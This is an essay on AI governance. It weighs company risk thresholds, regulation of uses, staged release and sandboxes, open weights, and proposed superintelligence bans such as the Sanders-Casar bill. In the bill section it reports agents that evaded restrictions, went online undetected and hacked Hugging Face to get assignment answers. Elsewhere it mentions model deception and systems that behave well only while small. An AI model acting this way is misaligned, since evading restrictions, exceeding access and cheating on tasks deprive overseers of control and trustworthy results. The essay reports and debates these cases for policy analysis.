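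### The reply that the decision has already been made

People who want a public body to decide first may object that a developer using thresholds runs a test instead of asking whether the capability should exist. An advocate of thresholds can answer that whoever wrote the threshold already asked this. In the hospital example, whoever chose 0.5 points made the decision, and the evaluator carries it out, much as a traffic officer enforces a speed limit that a council set.

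This is a good reply, and it is consistent with the four-step argument, because the threshold sets the acceptable level of harm, not the test. It also narrows the timing gap, because people can write a threshold years before anyone trains the model, and a developer that tests during training can stop before the model acquires the full ability.

But a test result can trigger only what someone decided when setting the threshold, and most people who set thresholds have decided something narrower than whether a capability should exist. OpenAI said it would halt development at its "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and Meta said it would stop until it had identified adequate mitigations. Both companies thus assumed that the capability may exist once someone has made it safe enough. Karnofsky openly makes a similar assumption. He writes that whether a commitment is wise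 depends on the particular risks, and his worked example provisionally assumes a commitment whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

An advocate might say that nobody has a reason to forbid a capability once its risk is tolerable. That is plausible for knowledge of biology, which also helps researchers develop medicines, but less convincing when people object to a capability for reasons other than misuse or accident. For instance, better security for the model's weights would not satisfy someone who opposes facial recognition because it lets the police track everyone.

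The reply also fails if the threshold doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI promised safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without saying how much would be sufficient. Google DeepMind's policy allowed the company to treat its security for a model past a threshold as adequate if it judged that the benefits of publishing the weights outweighed the risks. In both cases, someone inside the company makes the value judgement after seeing the test results, when the temptation to rationalise is greatest.

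In the salmon case, the WTO Appellate Body required a level of protection to be precise enough for others to apply. The same requirement would help here. xAI, one of the companies in METR's survey, came closer to meeting it by saying it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a set about biology and chemistry. An outsider could check that, although the figure measures how often a model answers such questions, not how likely anyone is to die as a result.

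### Who sets the threshold and who can change it

If the decision is made before testing, by writing the threshold, then whoever writes it must be entitled to decide. A company can be stricter with itself than the law requires without anyone's permission. But a threshold also permits everything below it, and in the hospital example the extra half a percentage point of risk falls on patients, who did not choose the number and may get little from the model.

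Few advocates of thresholds claim that developers have the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, says that deciding how much risk is acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse". Karnofsky thinks that developers should ultimately face stricter rules than they would write for themselves. The European court's reasoning in the Pfizer case was similar. It left institutions that answer to a parliament to decide what level of risk is unacceptable.

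The Seoul commitments only partly met this standard. Companies were to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", so governments could advise but companies made the decision. Laws in California and the EU have since required large developers to describe their thresholds, but still leave developers much of the choice about where to set them.

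The best defence of company thresholds is that they are prototypes. In 2024 no regulator had experience of testing for these abilities, and Karnofsky expected voluntary policies to show which rules were practical. Industry standards, outside audits and eventually regulation would follow. This justifies letting companies go first, but the justification weakens the longer they alone set the thresholds.

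The threshold must also stay fixed, at least while a model is under test. A developer that can rewrite its own limit has made a weaker promise than it appears. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The company dropped its pledge to pause in the February 2026 version, and one commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the change objected that commitments don't work that way.

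Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that a rigid promise helps only if the people who made it foresaw the situation correctly. Otherwise, it can push a company into expensive measures that do little for safety. He thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but that changing a policy should not always be hard.

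Karnofsky is right that a threshold should be open to revision. European governments must consider reviewing their decisions about radiation when important new evidence appears, and nobody thinks this makes those decisions empty. But a threshold loses its purpose if the developer whose model is about to fail can relax it on its own authority. For Karnofsky's reply to work, someone other than the developer must have to approve any loosening. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe a modest step in this direction. When Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by how little its model adds to the existing risk, its board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the report that makes the case.

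Some policies specify in advance when they can be loosened. Karnofsky's 2024 paper suggests an "escape clause" that would let a company abandon its commitments if a rival with no such commitments is close to building more capable models. The Frontier Model Forum describes OpenAI's version, which was narrower. If a rival released a similar model without comparable protections, OpenAI could reduce its own, provided it confirmed that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announced the change and remained more protective than the rival.

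A company that uses such a clause keeps its word, because it stated the exception in advance. But the clause makes the limit depend on the least careful developer, who never agreed to any threshold. A public authority with power over all the developers would have much less need for the clause, though it would still face competitors abroad.

A developer can also adjust the estimate instead of the limit. In the hospital example, lowering the estimate from 2.6% to 2.4% lets the model pass, and because the figure rests partly on expert judgement, an outsider would struggle to show that the change was dishonest. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that risk thresholds create this incentive. They propose that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to divide a scenario into stages and ask different assessors about each, so that no assessor sees how their answer affects the result.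 Capability thresholds create a similar incentive. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic itself argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Thresholds work best against a small number of sudden catastrophes that people can describe beforehand. Karnofsky accepts that they suit other harms poorly, especially those that build up through many smaller incidents. If most employers in a country came to rank applicants with the same software, the harm could grow without any model becoming more capable, so a capability threshold might never trigger a response. Karnofsky suggests that for such harms it may be better to watch for dangerous developments and react to them than to commit in advance.

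## The case for regulating uses and learning from deployment

Karnofsky advised watching for harms that build up slowly and reacting to them. People who would regulate uses rather than capabilities recommend much the same for nearly all AI. They think that for most capabilities, nobody needs to make a general decision about whether the capability should exist, and that nobody could make one well.

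### Why harm depends on use

The best-known advocates of this view are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. Their newsletter essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) uses the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may contain only a notice that a project deadline is near. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the AI model that wrote the email. A developer could reliably stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails. Biology poses the same problem, because most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general.

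If harm depends this much on context, a legislature deciding whether the ability to write persuasively should exist has to weigh every use, including uses nobody has thought of yet. It can more easily decide whether employers may use AI to rank applicants. This view is therefore compatible with the four-step argument, as long as someone makes the prior decision for each practice.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion based on how developers build models. Regulators can examine the purpose of software trained to make one kind of decision, such as who gets a loan. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, so a rule for all its uses has to rely on technical properties, such as the computing power used to train it. A limit on computing power would miss a small bot that spreads misinformation but might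 catch a large climate model.

Companies can also get around technical rules. European law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues say the resulting crops may be as risky as those the law targeted, or riskier.

Narayanan and Kapoor add a political argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will settle the matter. They also regard estimates of its probability as personal judgements, since there are no similar past events to count. A government that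 restricted a capability on such grounds could not justify the restriction to people who reject its premises. But the principle is less one-sided than they suggest, because people might also reasonably reject being exposed to the risks of a released model.

They allow a few exceptions. They want models to refuse to produce output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the subject consented. They corrected the essay, but added that refusing to generate any nudity is still a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write any emails.

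That correction weakens the general argument, because it shows that a developer can sensibly withhold an ability even when its harm depends on context, provided that little of value is lost. Someone then has to judge how much good the ability does as a whole. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the setting where people use it.

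### Collingridge's dilemma

Regulators who judge a use by its effects have to wait for those effects. The British scholar David Collingridge described this difficulty in 1980, and Genus and Stirling quote the passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

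If a public body decides in advance whether an AI capability should exist, it has to decide while little is known about the risks. The economist Bronwyn Howell gives an example in Pethokoukis and Howell's *Regulating AI* (2024), an interview for the American Enterprise Institute. Early rules for cars required a man with a flag to walk in front, because people knew how much harm runaway horses and carriages could do. But an engine was easier to control than a horse, and pedestrians learned to watch for the flag instead of the car. When the flags were no longer used, pedestrians were not prepared for how fast cars could go. Howell asks how anyone will learn the risks of AI if developers do not release it.

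Collingridge's own answer was to prefer technologies that people can correct. He judged a technology by how quickly people would discover a mistake, how much it would cost to fix, and whether they had kept other options open. He found that large irrigation schemes, nuclear power and the US space shuttle did badly on these criteria because they took years to build, came in large units, tied up a lot of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure. He concluded that people should avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps.

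This advice supports releasing a system to see what happens only where mistakes are easy to reverse, and it counts against releasing systems that many people soon depend on. Wang and colleagues report that companies building on generative AI increasingly rely on a few providers for models, data and computing power, the kind of dependence Collingridge warned about.

Advocates of adaptive regulation want the law to require regulators to review each rule periodically and update it based on what has happened. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this approach as the default for new technologies, because regulators start with little information and the technology keeps changing. For extreme risks, the paper instead recommends that regulators first specify the possible disaster and then use scenarios to plan for it, before there is any experience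 to learn from.

A government can also use the demand for evidence as a reason to do nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites California Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill after critics objected that there was little scientific evidence of the harms it addressed. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by calling for laws that produce evidence, such as requirements to report failures and legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers.

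### Treating a new technology as an experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) works out what learning in small steps would require. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to assess its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a camera and display worn like glasses, was experimental in this sense, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Introducing an experimental technology is a social experiment whether or not anyone calls it one, so van de Poel asks what would make the experiment acceptable.

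To answer this, van de Poel compared three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted their rules into sixteen conditions for technology. Developers should first learn what they reasonably can by other means, such as laboratory tests. Once the technology is in use, someone must monitor it and be able and willing to stop it. Its use should grow gradually, without locking society into it. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and the people affected should be able to influence it and withdraw from it. Harm should be reversible or, if it can't be reversed, compensated. Van de Poel offers the conditions as a framework for argument, and other considerations can override them.

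Under these conditions, a government might let twenty employers use applicant-ranking software for a year. Researchers would compare the people hired using the software with those hired by ordinary means, applicants could ask for a person to read their applications, and the permission would lapse unless the government renewed it.

Such a trial could reveal things that no laboratory test can. Mollen (2025), in *LLMs beyond the lab*, points out that standard tests may look only for abilities that evaluators already know about, and that a good score may not carry over to a school or an office. Some effects, such as job losses, are not properties of the model. Mollen also notes that critics think philosophers have used the word "experiment" so broadly that it explains nothing. The word is still useful if it is used strictly. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which applies van de Poel's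 approach to biofuels, notes that people can cancel or adjust an experiment, and a rollout that nobody can stop does not meet that standard.

### Sandboxes and staged release

A regulatory sandbox is the most formal tool for learning this way. The law firm CMS describes the EU AI Act's sandboxes as supervised environments where providers can develop, train and test new systems, sometimes under real-world conditions. The provider and the authority learn how one system performs, what risks it creates and whether it can meet the Act's requirements. Article 57 of the Act lets the national authority suspend testing, temporarily or permanently, if nothing can effectively reduce a significant risk.

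Only Spain had a sandbox running in August 2025, and sixteen member states had announced no plans for one, according to European Parliament research cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Spain's sandbox had hosted twelve high-risk systems. Every member state was supposed to have a sandbox by 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed the deadline by a year (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

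In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group and widens access as it learns how people use and misuse it. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can read the requests, suspend abusive accounts and withdraw the model. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is easier to catch misuse by monitoring requests than to build a model that refuses it, because an investigator can examine hundreds of requests from one account together. But in 2024 they knew of no reliable evidence about how well such monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

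A staged release can also give defenders a head start. For example, a developer can offer a model that is good at finding software flaws to the people who fix them before releasing it more widely. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such arrangements can help, but expect freely available models to catch up within a few months.

The power to stop differs greatly between these methods, and it disappears once a developer publishes the model's weights:

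| Method | What people can learn | Who can stop it | What stopping achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | How one system performs under supervision | The national authority, or the provider by leaving | Ends the test |
| Staged release on the developer's computers | How growing numbers of people use and misuse the model | The developer, or a regulator if the law allows | Ends access to the model |
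| Publication of the weights | What anyone does with the model, if they report it | Nobody | Prevents new official downloads, but existing copies remain |

All these methods depend on someone reporting what goes wrong. Howell found it reassuring that a Stanford count showed only 123 AI incidents in 2023, given how many people used the technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that the AI Incident Database draws on news reports, so it leaves out whatever journalists miss. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also finds important limits in the EU's reporting duty. Its examples of the danger of underreporting include a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal. An OpenAI agent was responsible, and the government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare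 breach* (2026).

### Models that nobody can recall

Publishing a model's weights is a serious problem for an approach that relies on correcting mistakes. Anyone can copy the weights, run them privately and retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer can no longer see what these users ask or cut them off. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019. It could have stopped after any of them but could not have withdrawn those already published.

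Narayanan and Kapoor reply that withholding weights achieves little, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. They also think restricting AI to a few companies makes society more fragile. In the 2000s, worms spread rapidly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one dominant AI model could likewise affect every product built on it. Open models also let outsiders study the risks and let defenders use the same tools as attackers.

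They would therefore judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to existing risks. In 2024 they reported that the marginal risk of open models was low for finding software flaws automatically but substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. The first finding may not hold for newer models. By 2026 they were warning that AI might again give attackers the advantage, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were poorly defended.

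Their reply shows that withholding weights may only delay the spread of an ability. Publication is still irreversible, though, and a delay is worth having if hospitals use it to repair their systems. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if one were ever built. It recommends cautiously promoting open releases for now while preparing to change course. If a government did change course, the change would affect only models that had not yet been published.

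### What it costs to police every use

Only the developer has to act to withhold a capability, but policing its uses may require everyone else to act. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this burden. For example, because any image might now be AI-generated, everyone has to learn new ways to judge whether a photograph is genuine. They think developers have a moral duty to bear a share of such burdens, but know of no legal way to make them do so.

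They also doubt that the US government is good at the work their approach would require: passing laws, funding defences, coordinating agencies and warning the organisations at risk. In their 2026 essay, they suggest that restrictions on AI companies tempt politicians partly because the executive can impose them alone.

Supporters of regulating uses reply that restrictions are more burdensome than they appear. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken decades of inspections, diplomacy and even military confrontation, although those weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so containing a capability might require a government to license models, ban open weights and control what researchers publish. The United States once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later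 dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Whether defending against an ability costs less than withholding it depends on the ability. Email filters already exist and also stop human fraudsters, so using them against AI-written phishing adds little cost. Building a defence from nothing against an ability with few good uses could cost a country far more than withholding the ability. Governments can also regulate both an ability and its uses. An article on Lawfare notes that US aviation regulators approve each new aircraft design and also regulate who may fly the aircraft, how airlines maintain it and where it may land.

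### Who consents to the experiment

In 2025, researchers in Zurich drew severe criticism for posting AI-generated comments on Reddit without telling readers. Their accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). One information scientist called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I’ve ever seen". Yet companies routinely test generative AI on the public without research ethics review, as *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* complains in Issues in Science and Technology. If releasing a new technology is an experiment, its subjects seem to deserve a say before it starts.

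Van de Poel agrees, but doubts that each person can give informed consent. Nobody can identify everyone a new technology might affect, and even if they could, one person's refusal would block it, however large the benefits. The information people would need may also not exist yet. Van de Poel therefore replaces individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body, and adds rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it so that a majority cannot simply impose risks on a minority.

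That approval is a prior decision, though a narrower one than deciding whether a capability should exist, since the body can agree to a limited trial and end it later. The body still has to judge beforehand that the trial is worth its risks. People who want to learn from deployment therefore have to decide first, unless they let the developer decide for everyone.

The AI Act partly does this for real-world trials outside sandboxes. Article 60 generally requires the subjects' informed consent, with an exception for law enforcement, and lets them withdraw at any time. It also requires that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These protections end with the trial, and once most employers rank applicants by machine, a person who needs a job cannot easily withdraw.

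### Where the approach works and where it fails

Regulating uses works best when an ability has many ordinary purposes and its harms start small, are visible, and can be traced to someone who can stop them. Translation, drafting and much medical and office software fit this description. So does applicant ranking, as long as regulators can compare who gets hired and employers keep another way to choose applicants.

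Learning from deployment works less well when nobody can tell what caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where a crash quickly damages the manufacturer's reputation, with social media, where researchers still dispute how the products affect their users. They expect some uses of AI to resemble social media. People may argue about the effects of those uses for years while coming to depend on the product.

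The approach is weakest where the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe. Wang and colleagues generally want rules about uses, but they would restrict the technology itself if three conditions hold: rules about uses are impractical; the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of restricting it exceed the harm. In such cases a government may want to make an act "impossible rather than merely illegal". The obvious candidate is an AI model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on suppliers to screen orders for dangerous materials, which helps against every would-be attacker, but only if suppliers do it.

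Learning from deployment also assumes that a system's behaviour in small trials predicts its behaviour later. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system that took orders too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct. If they are wrong, and a system can behave well in every small trial but badly once it has more power, a gradual rollout would falsely reassure its operators.

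## The case for prohibition until safety and public consent are shown

Some people fear that a very capable AI system would show its faults only once it was too powerful to stop. They want to reverse the burden of proof, so that nobody may build such a system until its developers have shown that it will be safe. Many also want the public to agree before anyone starts.

The best-known demand of this kind is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the work has "strong public buy-in". Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans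 on essentially all cognitive tasks. Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement, including scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists.

### Safety and consent

Experiments on an AI system can provide evidence about whether it is safe, but not about whether the public wants it. A laboratory might show that its operators can always shut the system down, and other scientists might repeat the work and accept the result. A pollster can count the system's supporters, but someone still has to decide how many are enough, whose opinion matters and how long the answer remains valid.

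Because the Statement requires both conditions, the public could refuse a system that every scientist considered safe, and might have good reasons to. The Institute's concerns include economic displacement and the erosion of dignity, and a perfectly controllable superintelligence could still put most people out of work. The demand for consent therefore fits the four-step argument closely, because it leaves the public to make a judgement that testing cannot provide.

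The Statement does not specify who would declare that the conditions hold. Van de Poel, who also thought new technologies need collective approval, assigned the task to a democratically legitimate body. A government that adopted the Statement would have to create or choose such a body and decide what "broad" means when many of the relevant experts work for the companies that want to build the system.

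The evidence on public opinion favours the signatories but is limited. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the organisers' poll of 2,000 American adults found 64% agreement with their demand and 5% support for the status quo. The 64% combined people who would wait until superhuman AI is proven safe and controllable with people who would never develop it. The result is good evidence that strong public buy-in was missing in the United States in late 2025. It is weaker evidence for a permanent ban, because some of the 64% would presumably drop their opposition once they had that proof. Few respondents can have thought much about superintelligence before the poll, so their answers may also depend heavily on its wording.

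### Who has to prove what

Winner complained that the usual scientific standard treats a suspect practice as harmless until someone proves otherwise. The signatories want the opposite default for superintelligence. The better default depends on how bad it would be to forbid something safe compared with allowing something disastrous.

Suppose a disaster would do 99 times as much harm as success would do good. If the only choice were to build the system now or never, building it would be worthwhile only if the chance of disaster were below 1%.

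A conditional ban also lets people wait. Suppose that ten years of research would show for certain whether the system was safe, and that the delay would lose a tenth of the benefit. Building now would then be better than waiting only if the chance of disaster were below about 0.1%. Waiting loses much less of the benefit than never building, so a developer who wants to build now needs a much stronger case than if the only alternative were a permanent ban.

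The second calculation assumes that people can find out whether the system is safe without building it. If they can't, the ten years are only a delay, and a ban that was meant to be temporary never ends. This is a serious problem for the Statement, because scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "will be done safely" before they had one to examine. Nuclear regulators can review a reactor design more easily because engineers understand the physics and have run other reactors for decades.

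Supporters can answer that nobody should build a superintelligent system without good grounds for believing it can be controlled. This is persuasive if the possible disaster is human extinction. But the same reasoning would have stopped nearly every invention in history, so supporters must show that superintelligence is an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that nobody has shown this, and would reject both calculations because they distrust any estimate of the chance of catastrophe. A supporter might reply that allowing development also relies on a judgement of the odds, even if nobody writes a number down.

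### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law that would impose such a prohibition. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) justifies the bill partly by citing an incident that July. More than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and evaded the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to an assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

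The sponsors also quoted promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to halt or pause if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards, and accused the companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep them. Casar objected to voluntary commitments that reflect each company's tolerance for risk. That "is not how this works in any other industry", he said in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

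The bill has three main prohibitions, two of which have no built-in end:

- It permanently bans superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the term covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- It bans systems that have even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) says the bill lists six. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to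 modify the system's own functions.
- It pauses work on advanced AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before releasing the system to the public. A board of experts would advise the department. Congress would thus decide whether to allow superintelligence at all, while officials would decide about less capable systems.

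The precursor ban uses nearly every way of restricting a capability. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with one of the listed traits, even inside their own company. The penalties apply to reckless as well as intentional violations and run up to 20 years in prison for individuals. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published before the bill, Sanders and Casar also promise a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence built anyway.

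The sponsors say they are holding companies to their own words, but the bill goes further than those promises, which let a company resume once it had adequate safeguards. Under the bill, no safeguard would make superintelligence lawful. Unlike the Statement, the bill gives developers no way to meet the burden of proof, though a later Congress could repeal it.

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". Fortune also reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It has not become law, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the next Congress convenes in January 2027.

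### Definitions that catch existing models

A ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late, because the first violation could be the disaster the ban was meant to prevent. That is a good reason to also prohibit the steps leading to superintelligence. But prohibiting earlier steps would rule out a larger number of useful systems, and Reason argues that the precursor list would outlaw the leading companies' current models.

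The sponsors themselves supplied the best evidence for this when they said in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits. The trait of deceiving people is even harder to confine, because a model that can write a convincing villain or bluff at poker can deceive, whether or not it ever lies to its users.

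The definition of superintelligence itself also became broader on its way from the Statement to Congress:

| Text | What counts as superintelligence, measured against people |
|---|---|
| Preamble to the Statement, October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so |
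| Bill, as Stan reports it, 23 September 2026 | AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks |

The sponsors narrowed their first version, under which a system only had to equal human performance to be covered. But "human performance" could still mean that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field. A current model might be illegal if the standard is the average adult and legal if it is the best specialist, and someone could go to prison depending on which standard applies.

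Prosecutors would therefore need tests. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. Whether doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research is debatable, so Congress would have to say how much acceleration it meant to forbid. A ban would still require capability evaluation, but a positive result would make the model unlawful instead of obliging the developer to add safeguards.

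The sponsors might reply that they intend to cover some existing models. Under the plan they announced, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model by altering it. Removal could work for an ability that is separate from the rest, such as detailed knowledge of how to culture a particular virus. But automating AI research draws on programming, mathematics and experiment planning, and a model without those abilities would be little use to most of the people who now pay for it.

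The pause avoids some of these problems by relying on a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which inspectors can count far more easily than they can measure deception. Sanders and Casar would use this threshold to halt development. The EU AI Act uses the same threshold but lets development continue. Under the Act, a general-purpose model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its provider takes on extra duties.

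Later, in November 2026, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. He wanted the restriction to last until people had better control of the situation, which is closer to the Statement's conditional form. But when asked how it would work, Casar pointed back to the larger bill, which, Reason found, mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

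A workable prohibition could cover a practice instead of a capability. For example, a company might be forbidden to let AI systems design their successors unless human researchers approved each major step, but anyone could still use the same systems to write other software. The difficulty would then be enforcement, because inspectors would have to determine whether researchers had actually read the work they approved.

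### What people would give up

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, responded to the bill by calling a ban on advances in AI a profound mistake. It argued that more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026).

Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs, and stresses that the bill would not pause all AI. The Future of Life Institute likewise thinks that AI tools could help solve pressing problems without anyone building superintelligence. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of the benefit depends on the systems that the law would forbid. A ban on machines that surpass people at nearly everything takes little from patients if a specialised model can find a new antibiotic, but a great deal if only a superintelligent system could cure Alzheimer's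 disease. Nobody knows which diseases would require a forbidden system, and such uncertainty is a drawback of any prohibition on something new.

The drawbacks of the pause would be felt sooner, and would affect models much closer to those people already use. Because the pause lasts until the department is fully staffed, a president or Senate that disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and companies eager to resume would have to lobby for their own regulator to be staffed.

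The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, accepts part of the sponsors' case. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) allows that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people have better ideas about how to regulate AI and make it do what its makers intend. He opposes a permanent, unilateral ban. The Statement's conditions would address his objection to permanence, since they leave open the possibility of building superintelligence later, but not his objection to acting unilaterally.

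### Rivals who do not stop

If the United States stopped, developers elsewhere might carry on. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* made this objection to an earlier Sanders proposal for a moratorium on data centres, arguing that AI's potential did not justify one when China was not slowing down. President Donald Trump has described the matter as a race, saying in September 2026 that "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call.

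The objection is stronger the more safety the world would gain from the more careful side building superintelligence first. In a hypothetical example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if an American company builds it and 30% if a less careful foreign rival does. The American company will certainly build it unless there is a ban, in which case only the rival might. The ban then reduces the danger if the rival's chance of succeeding is below two in three, and increases it if that chance is higher. If catastrophe were equally likely whoever built the system, a ban could not make it more likely.

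This leaves out the possibility that the rival succeeds, keeps control of its superintelligence and uses it to dominate everyone else. People who expect the technology to be controllable worry most about that outcome, while those who expect nobody to control it see little advantage in building it first. The argument about rivals therefore depends largely on whether superintelligence can be controlled, and a better estimate of China's progress would not resolve it.

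An international ban would avoid the problem if countries could check that others were complying. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used in training and stop research that leads towards superintelligence, but people would keep access to current AI. Because the two countries do not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. Research would be harder to police, since much of it doesn't need large, visible facilities.

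Some developers say they would join a collective halt. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, as willing to support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, as in favour of trying to slow down on similar terms. Such statements commit the developers to little while nobody expects the condition to be met, but they suggest that at least some companies continue because of their rivals, not because they think the present pace is wise.

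Governments have not yet offered them that assurance. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. A year later, Trump told the assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Forkast reported that all G20 members endorsed principles that month that advise against creating new regulatory bodies for AI. On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office was still urging nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. By early December, governments had not reached the agreement the Call sought.

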